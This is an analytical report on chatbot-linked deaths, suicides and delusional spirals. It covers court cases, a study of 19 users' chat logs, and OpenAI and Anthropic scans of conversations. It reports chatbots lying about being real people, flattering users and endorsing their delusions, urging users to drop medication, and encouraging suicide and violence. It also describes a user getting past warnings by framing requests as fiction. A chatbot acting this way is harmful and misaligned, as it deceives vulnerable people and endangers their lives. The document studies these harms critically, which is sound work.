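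He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code. Shortly before, it had claimed to be a 20-minute drive away, just across the river.

Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat stating that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, next to a blue check mark like those Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

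On 25 March his family spent the day trying to keep him at home. Linda argued with him, put their daughter on the phone, sent him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 that evening he set off for the station at a jog. He fell near a car park about two miles away and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

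Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it lets chatbots claim to be real people. An internal policy document that Horwitz saw did not restrict such claims or proposals to meet in person. After Horwitz asked questions, Meta removed passages that had allowed romantic role play with children but kept the rules that let chatbots flirt with adults and give them false information. Four months after the death, Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter. Senator Josh Hawley called for an investigation, according to The Decoder.

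The chatbot urged Wongbandue to make the journey, but he suggested it first, so the safest classification is encouragement rather than direction. His daughter, Julie, finds it "insane" that a bot would say "Come visit me", and anyone who treats the address and door code it gave him as instructions could reasonably call it direction.

It is less clear whether the trip was drastic. It was a dangerous errand, because he was confused and in a hurry, nobody in New York was expecting him, and his family saw enough danger to call the police. But most people can take an evening train there safely, and a fall can happen anywhere, so the trip is a weaker example of drastic action than an armed man at a castle or an airport.

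### Who started it and what stood in the way

| User | Time with the chatbot | Who raised the act | What stood in the way | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | 23 days, thousands of messages | Chail, before he joined the app | A remembered reply from the chatbot, by his account; an armed officer | Encouragement |
| Soelberg | Months | Unknown; no public chat discusses the killing | Nothing in the public chats | Validation |
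| Gavalas | Weeks | Gemini, allegedly | A missing truck or a surveillance warning at the airport; hotline referrals before his death, according to Google | Direction, alleged |
| Wongbandue | About a thousand words | Wongbandue, after the chatbot proposed a meeting | His family and the police, who failed | Encouragement |

The cases of Chail, Gavalas and Wongbandue count as consequential compliance, though the Gavalas case depends on allegations. Soelberg's case belongs in the separate count of validation. The Gavalas case is the only one in which anyone claims that the chatbot introduced the idea of violence.

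The length of the conversations varied widely, and the shortest exchange ended in a death. Wongbandue's case suggests that someone with impaired judgment may not need months of exposure. The chatbot also did little to persuade him in the usual sense. It falsely told him it was a woman, and once he believed that, visiting her was natural. Julie thinks that if the bot hadn't answered that it was real, he probably wouldn't have believed someone was waiting for him in New York.

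False beliefs played a similar role in other cases. Soelberg thought that he was in danger from his mother, and Gavalas allegedly thought that he was rescuing his wife. In these cases, the chatbot generally supported the user's false beliefs, and the user acted in ways that would have made sense if those beliefs were true. The records contain almost no evidence of a chatbot arguing a sane, reluctant person into violence.

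The safeguards were mostly words, such as a notice about AI, a hotline number or a reply in favour of living. Only Chail is known to have said that one of these changed his mind, and it was a reply from the chatbot companion he loved. A physical obstacle was more effective for Gavalas, if he went home from the airport because the truck wasn't there. Wongbandue's family saw the danger most clearly but had no legal way to hold him.

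### Whether the acts served the chatbot or its maker

None of these acts benefited the company that made the chatbot. Luka, which makes Replika, gained nothing from an intruder at Windsor, nor did Meta from an old man's trip to catch a late train. Three of the four users died and the fourth went into custody, so the companies lost them as customers. The companies also faced lawsuits and bad publicity.

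Companies do want people to keep talking, though. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the company's chatbot policies reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, argued that the best way to sustain use is to exploit people's desire for validation. On that view, the flirting was meant to keep Wongbandue on Messenger, and his journey was a by-product.

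The Gavalas case is hard to classify. The alleged missions were meant to benefit Gemini, since he was supposed to free it from captivity and get it a body. Read literally, the complaint describes an AI system recruiting a man to commit violence on its behalf, which would make this directed persuasion.

A more ordinary explanation is that Gemini was playing a role. Captive machines that want bodies are common in science fiction, and a chatbot playing a devoted wife in such a story would be expected to write that kind of line. The truck Gavalas waited for never arrived, and Gemini then allegedly encouraged his death. A system really trying to obtain a robot would have had good reason to keep alive the only person working for its release.

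These points suggest that Gemini was writing fiction that Gavalas took for fact, but they don't prove it, because an incompetent attempt to pursue a goal could look much the same. The full log could show whether Gemini kept returning to the mission when Gavalas lost interest, which would suggest it was pursuing a goal, or merely developed whatever he responded to. On the present evidence, all four cases belong with undirected conversations.

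### Attacks that reached the courts in 2026

So far, no attack carried out in 2026 clearly meets the same test. The death of Bowen Wan in February 2026 does meet it, but it followed a change of medication. The attack that comes closest is the Tumbler Ridge shooting, also in February, but the published excerpts show at most that the chatbot validated the shooter.

Better evidence on Tumbler Ridge should now emerge. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that most of Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be made public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had argued that early disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation, and also cited privacy in British Columbia and an American law about stored communications. Corley rejected all three arguments, noting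 that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy and that much of the material had already appeared in the press.

She set a deadline of 8 December for the unredacted complaints. Only one name and any practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons may be deleted. Such instructions would count as information rather than urging, so the parts needed to judge whether ChatGPT urged the attack should remain.

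The lawsuits concern OpenAI's failure to alert the police, for which its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly expressed regret in April. In the order, Corley said another central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor and described mental health problems.

OpenAI has also argued in the litigation over the Florida State University shooting that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Because that defence concerns the company's knowledge and duties, a court could rule on it without deciding how to characterise the chatbot's messages.

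## Suicides and delusional spirals

Most reports of serious harm linked to chatbots concern suicide or delusion, and fewer concern attacks on other people. The suicide and delusion cases overlap, since Gavalas, Soelberg and some of the people below died while holding beliefs that a chatbot had allegedly reinforced. Suicide always counts as drastic action, so the question in those cases is how far the chatbot urged it. In delusion cases, the chatbot's agreement is usually clear from the log, but many of the users never do anything drastic.

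### Five suicides

In March 2023 the Belgian press reported the death of a man in his thirties who had talked for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow showed journalists the logs, in which Eliza reportedly encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. It also asked why he had not killed himself sooner if he wanted to die, and said that they would live together in paradise. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was making the app safer, partly by adding helpful text beneath risky exchanges. This report grades the case as encouragement, based on logs that journalists saw but that no court appears to have tested.

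Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had become intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in a lawsuit that he expressed suicidal thoughts in his last conversations with the chatbot and that it told him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love".

That message is hard to classify because, read literally, it is romantic and names no act. It encourages suicide only if "home" had come to mean death in their conversations, which is how his mother understood it. The case therefore counts as alleged encouragement, but the wording is weaker than in the other four cases.

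Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge said she was not prepared to accept that argument at that early stage, and she let the case proceed. She also treated the chatbot as a product, because the claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle, so no jury will decide what the message meant.

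Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. He died in April 2025. His parents claim that ChatGPT went from homework assistant to "suicide coach", Courthouse News reported. They allege that it gave him information about methods, offered to draft a note to his family and told him that he did not owe his parents survival. They also allege that when he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

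That last reply does not by itself count as urging suicide, because hiding a plan is different from carrying it out. But it may have done as much harm as anything else in the log, because it discouraged him from seeking the help he seems to have wanted. The reply about his parents and the offer to write a note come closer to encouragement, and the case is graded as alleged encouragement.

In court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and blamed improper use, since its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm, according to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, had found information elsewhere, and had bypassed warnings by claiming to be building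 a character. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using the system the way the company had programmed it to work.

Raine's history has no bearing on whether ChatGPT encouraged him, and a boy who had been suicidal for years may have been easier to encourage. The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but each time ChatGPT responded to signs of danger and then carried on the conversation. Raine's family argues in its complaint that OpenAI could have ended such conversations, as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training can weaken over long exchanges, A News reported.

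Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he killed himself in July 2025. His family is suing OpenAI over messages ChatGPT sent him in his last hours, including "you're not rushing, you're just ready". He had already said that he was going to kill himself, so this message was approval and encouragement, and it is less ambiguous than the message to Setzer.

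The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight of the suits against OpenAI. Four of them, including the Shamblin family's, allege that the company broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and only the Shamblin suit also alleges manslaughter. When the family sued, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

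Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant and mother from Alabama, died in June 2025. According to her family's lawsuit, she started using ChatGPT for routine tasks in December 2024 and came to see it as her friend, her love and eventually her God. The chatbot allegedly drafted religious texts about death and sacrifice and persuaded her that she had to die to fulfil a prophecy. It promised to keep her soul "eternally saved within its system" and that she would be resurrected, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Believed It Kept Woman's Soul Before Tragic Death, Lawsuit Claims*.

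According to the complaint, as reported in Slovenske novice's *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice*, Madison had been in hospital after an earlier suicide attempt. On the day she died, she asked ChatGPT whether she could go ahead, and it allegedly told her to proceed and that she had permission. OpenAI expressed its condolences and said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or psychological care and that the company keeps improving its safeguards.

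If the complaint is accurate, the chatbot introduced the idea that she had to die, so the grade is direction. The earlier attempt makes this less certain, because she may have brought up suicide herself. If the chatbot only gave her permission when she asked, the grade would still be encouragement.

In February 2026, a California judge combined twelve suits against OpenAI, including Raine's and Shamblin's, and recommended that a San Francisco court handle them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a second judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side in August. Madison's family sued in the same court in June. None of these steps decided what effect ChatGPT's messages had. OpenAI describes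 ChatGPT as a service, and product liability law traditionally covers only products. National Law Review expects that if the court agrees with OpenAI that ChatGPT is a service, the ruling will be decisive.

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Two men who survived their delusions have given much fuller accounts than any lawsuit over a death can. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. Kashmir Hill reported his story in the New York Times that June. Torres had recently been through a break-up, but he and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality.

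ChatGPT told him he was one of a group of souls placed in a false world to wake it from within. For about a week, he believed this and tried to escape. When he asked how, and listed the drugs he was taking, it told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and have as little contact with people as possible. He did what it said and cut himself off from friends and family. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, ChatGPT said he could.

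Torres did not jump or attack anyone, and he kept going to work, where he used the same chatbot for office tasks. Eventually he accused it of lying. It replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and told him to alert OpenAI and the press. He believed this too and contacted Hill. Nothing supports the claim about the other 12, which was probably as fictional as the rest. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

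ChatGPT's instructions about Torres's medicine count as direction, because he had asked how to escape and ChatGPT proposed the change of drugs. Whether following them was drastic depends on the medicine and the dose, since some anti-anxiety drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly and others merely unpleasant. The extra ketamine makes it more likely that a doctor would have foreseen grave harm. His case probably counts as consequential compliance, though less certainly than Bowen Wan's.

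Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi because of a video his young son had watched. He spent about 300 hours talking to it over 21 days in May 2025. Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the exchange in the New York Times that August. Brooks said ordinary mathematics seemed too flat a way to describe the world, and ChatGPT praised the insight. In their exchanges, the idea developed into a theory that could supposedly break the encryption protecting the internet and power a levitation beam.

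Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It told him that the discovery was real and that he had to warn people. He wrote to computer security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and hardly anyone answered. Then he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him there was almost no chance it was true. He confronted ChatGPT, which then said it had made the story up.

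Brooks's case does not count as consequential compliance. ChatGPT urged him to act and he did, but writing to an agency about an imaginary danger is not drastic, since it is neither grave nor hard to reverse. His letters were embarrassing and the three weeks did him real harm, but he injured nobody. He sued OpenAI in Los Angeles in November 2025, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists his suit among the combined cases.

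### How a spiral grows

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user and the chatbot build up a false belief by confirming each other. Torres's and Brooks's exchanges followed a similar pattern. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations collected from 19 people harmed by their chatbot use, and there are signs of the pattern in those conversations too.

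A delusional spiral tends to begin with something ordinary. One participant wanted career advice, and another was writing a screenplay. The conversation then moves to a subject on which nothing will quickly prove a reply wrong, such as consciousness or the nature of time. A mistake about whether reality is a simulation, for example, may never show up the way a spreadsheet error does when the totals don't add up.

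The chatbot then restates what the user said in grander terms. One user wondered in passing whether an inability to feel stillness might prevent an AI from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Later replies treat the grander version as established and add to it. Another participant asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot created a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the participant went on to develop with it.

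Many users eventually have doubts and naturally ask the chatbot about them. Brooks did this repeatedly, but he was asking the same program that had produced the error, and all its earlier praise was still in the conversation. Outside evidence can also fail to settle doubts. One participant gave the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. Disagreement from other people could then look like part of the suppression.

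Meanwhile, users often form a relationship with the chatbot. Some participants designed rituals and coded messages to check that a new session was still with "their" chatbot, and one planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. This takes up hours they could spend with people who might object, and Torres cut off his family on the chatbot's advice.

Finally, the belief gives the user a reason to act. A man who thinks he has broken the internet's encryption has reason to warn somebody, and one who thinks the world is false has reason to look for a way out. The chatbot may suggest the act, as it did to Torres, or the user may think of it himself. Not every spiral gets this far, and people who describe their own spiral afterwards may make it sound more orderly than it was. Moore and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which even an ideally rational user can spiral.

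A source outside the conversation helped Brooks escape his delusional spiral. When Torres had doubts, he took them back to the same chatbot and came to believe a different false story.

### What 19 users' logs contain

Moore and colleagues gathered their chat logs between September 2025 and January 2026 from people who responded to a survey about chatbot harm and from the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. They excluded eight logs that were not in English, were hard to process or contained no sign of delusion. The remaining 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person supplied 31% of all the messages, so the researchers usually calculated a rate for each participant and averaged those rates.

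There was too much text to label by hand. The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or a chatbot might write, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient. They then had another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a code, with the three preceding messages as context. A match required a score of at least 7 for most codes and at least 9 for the codes about harm.

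To check the results, people labelled 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the majority of them 78% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57. The people's kappa with one another was only 0.61, so the categories are partly a matter of judgement. The model erred mainly by reporting too many matches. People confirmed 183 of the 299 it reported in the test, or 61%.

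This affects some findings far more than others. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages and in all but one of the logs. People confirmed 13 of the 14 sampled matches for this code, so the figure is fairly reliable.

The figures for flattery are less reliable. Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages, and people confirmed 15 of the 18 matches they checked. Chatbots also attached grand or historic significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, but people confirmed only 4 of the 13 matches they checked. If that proportion held for all the matches, the true share would be about 12%. The study's figure for sycophancy as a whole is above 70% of chatbot messages in one place and above 80% in another. Both totals include summaries of what the user had just said, which good listeners also give.

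The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.5% of theirs. The gap suggests that the chatbots did more than repeat what users said, but it doesn't show who led whom into the delusions, because a chatbot's replies are often longer than the user's messages and have more room for a false claim.

The researchers also tested which messages came before long stretches of further conversation. They fitted a regression for each code:

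log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The ratio of remaining length with the code to remaining length without it is exp(β₁). This ratio was above 2 for romantic interest expressed by the user or the chatbot, and above 1.5 for a chatbot's claim to be sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

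Declarations of love may keep people talking, but the regression doesn't account for differences between users. Someone who comes for romance may have longer conversations than someone who wants help with a letter, whatever the chatbot replies. The researchers describe these results as correlations and call for studies that could establish cause.

### How the chatbots answered talk of suicide and violence

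Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, because these messages matter most. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent. The table gives the share of confirmed messages that were followed by each kind of reply within three messages. One user message could receive several kinds of reply.

| What the user expressed | Confirmed messages | Chatbot acknowledged the feelings | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated harm |
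|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Thoughts of violence against others | 82 | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The study gives two versions of the last figure. Chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases according to one passage, but in a third of cases according to the introduction and the chart. The 17% is probably a mix-up with the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence, which is also 17%.

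In one example from this category, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The reply encouraged an attack the user had proposed, and it is a clearer example of encouragement than anything in the published excerpts from Tumbler Ridge.

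Both percentages in the last column are nonetheless uncertain. They represent only about 7 suicidal messages and 27 or 28 violent ones. People checked the users' messages in full but only a sample of the chatbots' replies. They confirmed three of ten sampled matches for facilitating violence and three of ten for self-harm. Replies that directly follow a threat may be easier to classify than the sampled ones, so cutting the percentages by 70% would be wrong, but the true numbers could be much lower.

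The messages were also unevenly spread, with only two participants sending five or more violent messages and only three sending five or more suicidal ones. So the one-in-three figure is no guide to how chatbots answer violent users in general. It also mostly reflects an older model, GPT-4o, which accounted for 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify. They found sycophancy and delusions with GPT-5 too, but had too little data to compare the two models.

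A sample of people who came forward because they had been harmed can still reveal a lot about how the harm happens. It proves that certain exchanges occur, such as a chatbot encouraging violence or dismissing contrary evidence. The logs can also show the order in which things tend to happen. If the same sequence appears in the logs of several people who never met, it is less likely to be the product of one unusual user.

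Such a sample cannot show how often spirals occur. The researchers excluded logs without delusions, so every participant had a spiral, and nobody knows how many other users would have qualified.

The sample also does not show that sycophancy sets off spirals, because it has no comparison group. Heavy users who never became deluded may have received just as much flattery. If so, the cause would have to lie partly in the users or their circumstances. The researchers warn that their codes describe the 19 logs and should not be used to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

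### From believing to acting

Even among these 19 people, drastic action was rarer than delusion. The study's short summaries include one drastic act, a suicide during a conversation with a chatbot. That user had also decided they had to kill OpenAI employees, but the summary describes no attack. Other participants believed they could communicate telepathically or had invented faster-than-light travel. One tried to found a church, and another decided to notify space agencies about a supposed way to see the future.

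One in 19 can't be read as an estimate of how often believers act, because the survey may have missed both people who acted and people who didn't. Someone who has died can't fill in a survey, though a relative can submit the log, and someone awaiting trial has good reason not to. Missing these people would make the share too low. But people whose delusions passed quietly may never have thought of themselves as harmed, and it would be too high if they didn't respond.

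Part of the gap comes from how people hold beliefs. Moore and colleagues note that delusions vary in how firmly patients believe them and how much they affect behaviour. Torres was convinced enough to stop taking his medicine, but he asked the chatbot about stepping off a building and did not act on its answer. Brooks wrote to the authorities while still asking whether any of it was real.

The content of the belief also seems to matter. Brooks gave a warning, which would have been the right response if his theory had been true. Madison had allegedly come to believe that death would lead to a new life through the chatbot, and Eliza had told the Belgian user much the same. A belief like that makes dying look reasonable, whereas people who believe a false theory of physics usually do nothing more drastic than send emails that go unanswered.

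## What scans of millions of conversations found

Two AI companies have tried to measure how often chatbot conversations go wrong, which can't be estimated from the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The companies used software to scan large samples of ordinary conversations. OpenAI looked for signs of mental illness, suicidal intent and emotional attachment among ChatGPT's users. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort what people believed, valued or did. Both found rates of around one in a thousand, but they counted different things in different units, and neither counted drastic action.

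### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. For each kind of sign, the paper gives a share of weekly users and a share of messages. The last column of the table converts the share of users into a number of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
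|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also covers hints and suicidal thoughts.

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The total would be 2.4 million if nobody did both, and 1.2 million if everyone did both.

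To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and how ChatGPT should respond, and outside clinicians reviewed them. A team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error in its post, and warned that the estimates may change materially.

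At the average of 26 messages per user per week, the percentages imply about four flagged messages for each user with possible psychosis or mania. That is too few for a diagnosis, which is presumably why OpenAI refers to "possible signs".

The user percentages also leave out what ChatGPT replied. Someone who writes that he plans to kill himself counts once, whether ChatGPT persuades him to call a friend or tells him to go ahead. The 1.2 million are people who seemed to be at risk, and many of them would have been at risk even if they had never used a chatbot.

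### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures like these. In a footnote, it compares its scanner to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An example with invented error rates shows why. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a true case, the share OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. Suppose also that the scanner flags 99% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of all other messages (its specificity). The table shows what it would do with 10 million messages.

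| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Other messages | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| **Total** | **10,989** | **9,989,011** | **10,000,000** |

Only 990 of the 10,989 flags are right, or about 9%. The general formula, where p is the share of messages that are true cases, is:

share of flags that are right = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

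When p is this small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the specificity. At a specificity of 99.99%, about half the flags would be correct, and at 99.999%, about 91% would be.

A company that knows its false-alarm rate can correct for it. In the example, it would subtract the 9,999 expected false alarms from the 10,989 flags and adjust slightly for missed cases. But a tiny error in the specificity would make the correction useless. If the specificity were 99.89% rather than 99.9%, false alarms alone would produce about 11,000 flags, and the scan would be consistent with no true cases.

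OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates of its own scanner. The scanner in the example would flag 0.11% of messages, 11 times the share OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. So OpenAI must have used a stricter process or corrected its raw count. Its estimates could still be too high if many of the remaining flags are false, or too low if its scanner misses people who only hint at what they intend.

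### Whether ChatGPT's replies improved

In the same post, OpenAI said an update to GPT-5 had greatly reduced the number of bad replies, meaning any that did not fully comply with its guides. It compared models in three ways.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in bad replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Compliance in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
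| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. This makes it hard to tell whether the clinicians were harsher judges or just had a different baseline. They also agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

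The main omission is the starting rate of bad replies in real use. A 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave far more people with bad replies.

The automated tests can't fill that gap, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce failures. Multiplying the 9% failure rate on suicide by 1.2 million users therefore wouldn't show how many people get a bad reply each week. A reply can also fall short of the guides without urging anything, for example by being cold or, presumably, by leaving out a hotline number.

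OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. That would be an important improvement if it holds in real use, since the company had admitted in August that its safety training could weaken over long exchanges.

Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, had already warned against relying on this kind of disclosure. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes him as writing that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". The day after OpenAI's post, the New York Times published his essay arguing that the company wasn't doing enough about these problems, Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reported.

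Adler's warning applies more to the improvements than to the prevalence figures. OpenAI put the 65–80% reduction in the post's subtitle without giving the starting rates. The prevalence figures were unflattering and led to headlines such as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Still, OpenAI chose the definitions, the sample and when to publish, so an outside audit of the same conversations would be better evidence than any of its percentages.

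OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer prevalence figures. If the same percentages held at 1.2 billion weekly users, there would be 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. But the models and the users have changed since, and OpenAI cautions that later measurements may not be comparable.

### How Anthropic scanned Claude's conversations

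*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives far more detail about its method. It used a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looks for what it calls disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs (reality distortion), with value judgements that aren't really their own (value judgement distortion), or acting against their own values (action distortion).

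First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code. It kept 110,233, or about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. The ratings measure how likely a conversation was to lead someone astray, whether or not it did. The table simplifies the criteria for two of the types.

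| Level | Reality distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude lets a doubtful claim pass | The user asks for advice on small decisions |
| Moderate | Claude tells a user that a neighbour could well be spying through the television | The user repeatedly asks what to do about a job application or a relationship |
| Severe | Claude supports a user's belief that her husband is poisoning her, over 40 or more messages | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

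If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

Reality distortion is close to what this report calls validation. Action distortion is a poor match for urging, because it mostly measures how much the user delegates. One example of severe action distortion is a user who spends more than 60 messages getting help with dating. A single confident instruction to stop taking a medicine might be rated only moderate, even though it could kill someone.

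The first step also makes the results less useful for studying violence. Haiku had instructions to discard clear requests for harmful, illegal or dangerous content, because the researchers didn't think Claude should empower people with malicious aims. It was supposed to keep doubtful cases, but it might have discarded a conversation like Chail's, in which a user announces a plan to kill someone, before anybody counted it.

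### Potential and signs of action

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048%, or about 720 conversations |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 270 conversations |

Signs of action distortion (the last column) were slightly more common than severe potential for it (the middle column) because the last column also includes conversations with moderate potential.

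About 40% of the conversations in these averages involved software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any type. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8% in the paper and about 9.5% in a chart published by Anthropic. The rate is therefore much higher than average for people who use a chatbot mainly to talk about their lives.

About 1 conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis or completely isolated. Signs that a distortion had happened were more common among more vulnerable users, and this link was strongest for those who were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Some users in suicidal crises refused every hotline Claude suggested, often angrily. A count of hotline referrals, like the one OpenAI cites in the Raine case, is therefore weak evidence that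 a user was getting help.

### What the users did

A conversation counted as actual reality distortion only if there was evidence that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. A user who adopted a false belief and told Claude that it had completely changed his understanding could qualify without acting on the belief. So the 0.048% is mostly useful as a measure of belief, not as the share of conversations that led to an act.

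Sharma and colleagues did find users in these conversations who had cancelled subscriptions, filed documents, sent confrontational messages, ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and damage to health. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

To meet the stricter test for action distortion, a user had to have done something because of Claude and then expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that the act didn't reflect their own judgement. Typically, the user sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and soon regretted it. One user complained, "you made me do stupid things." The category also includes people who regretted relying on Claude itself, so some of the 0.018% may involve no act towards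 anyone else.

Few of these acts would count as drastic. Sending an embarrassing text wouldn't, nor would ending most relationships. Legal trouble and damaged health could be signs of something worse, but the summaries leave out what the users had done. One group of conversations with severe action distortion potential is more worrying, because it included people who told Claude they had followed its instructions on managing medication and on life-threatening situations. Wan's case shows how dangerous that can be, though the advice in these conversations may have been good.

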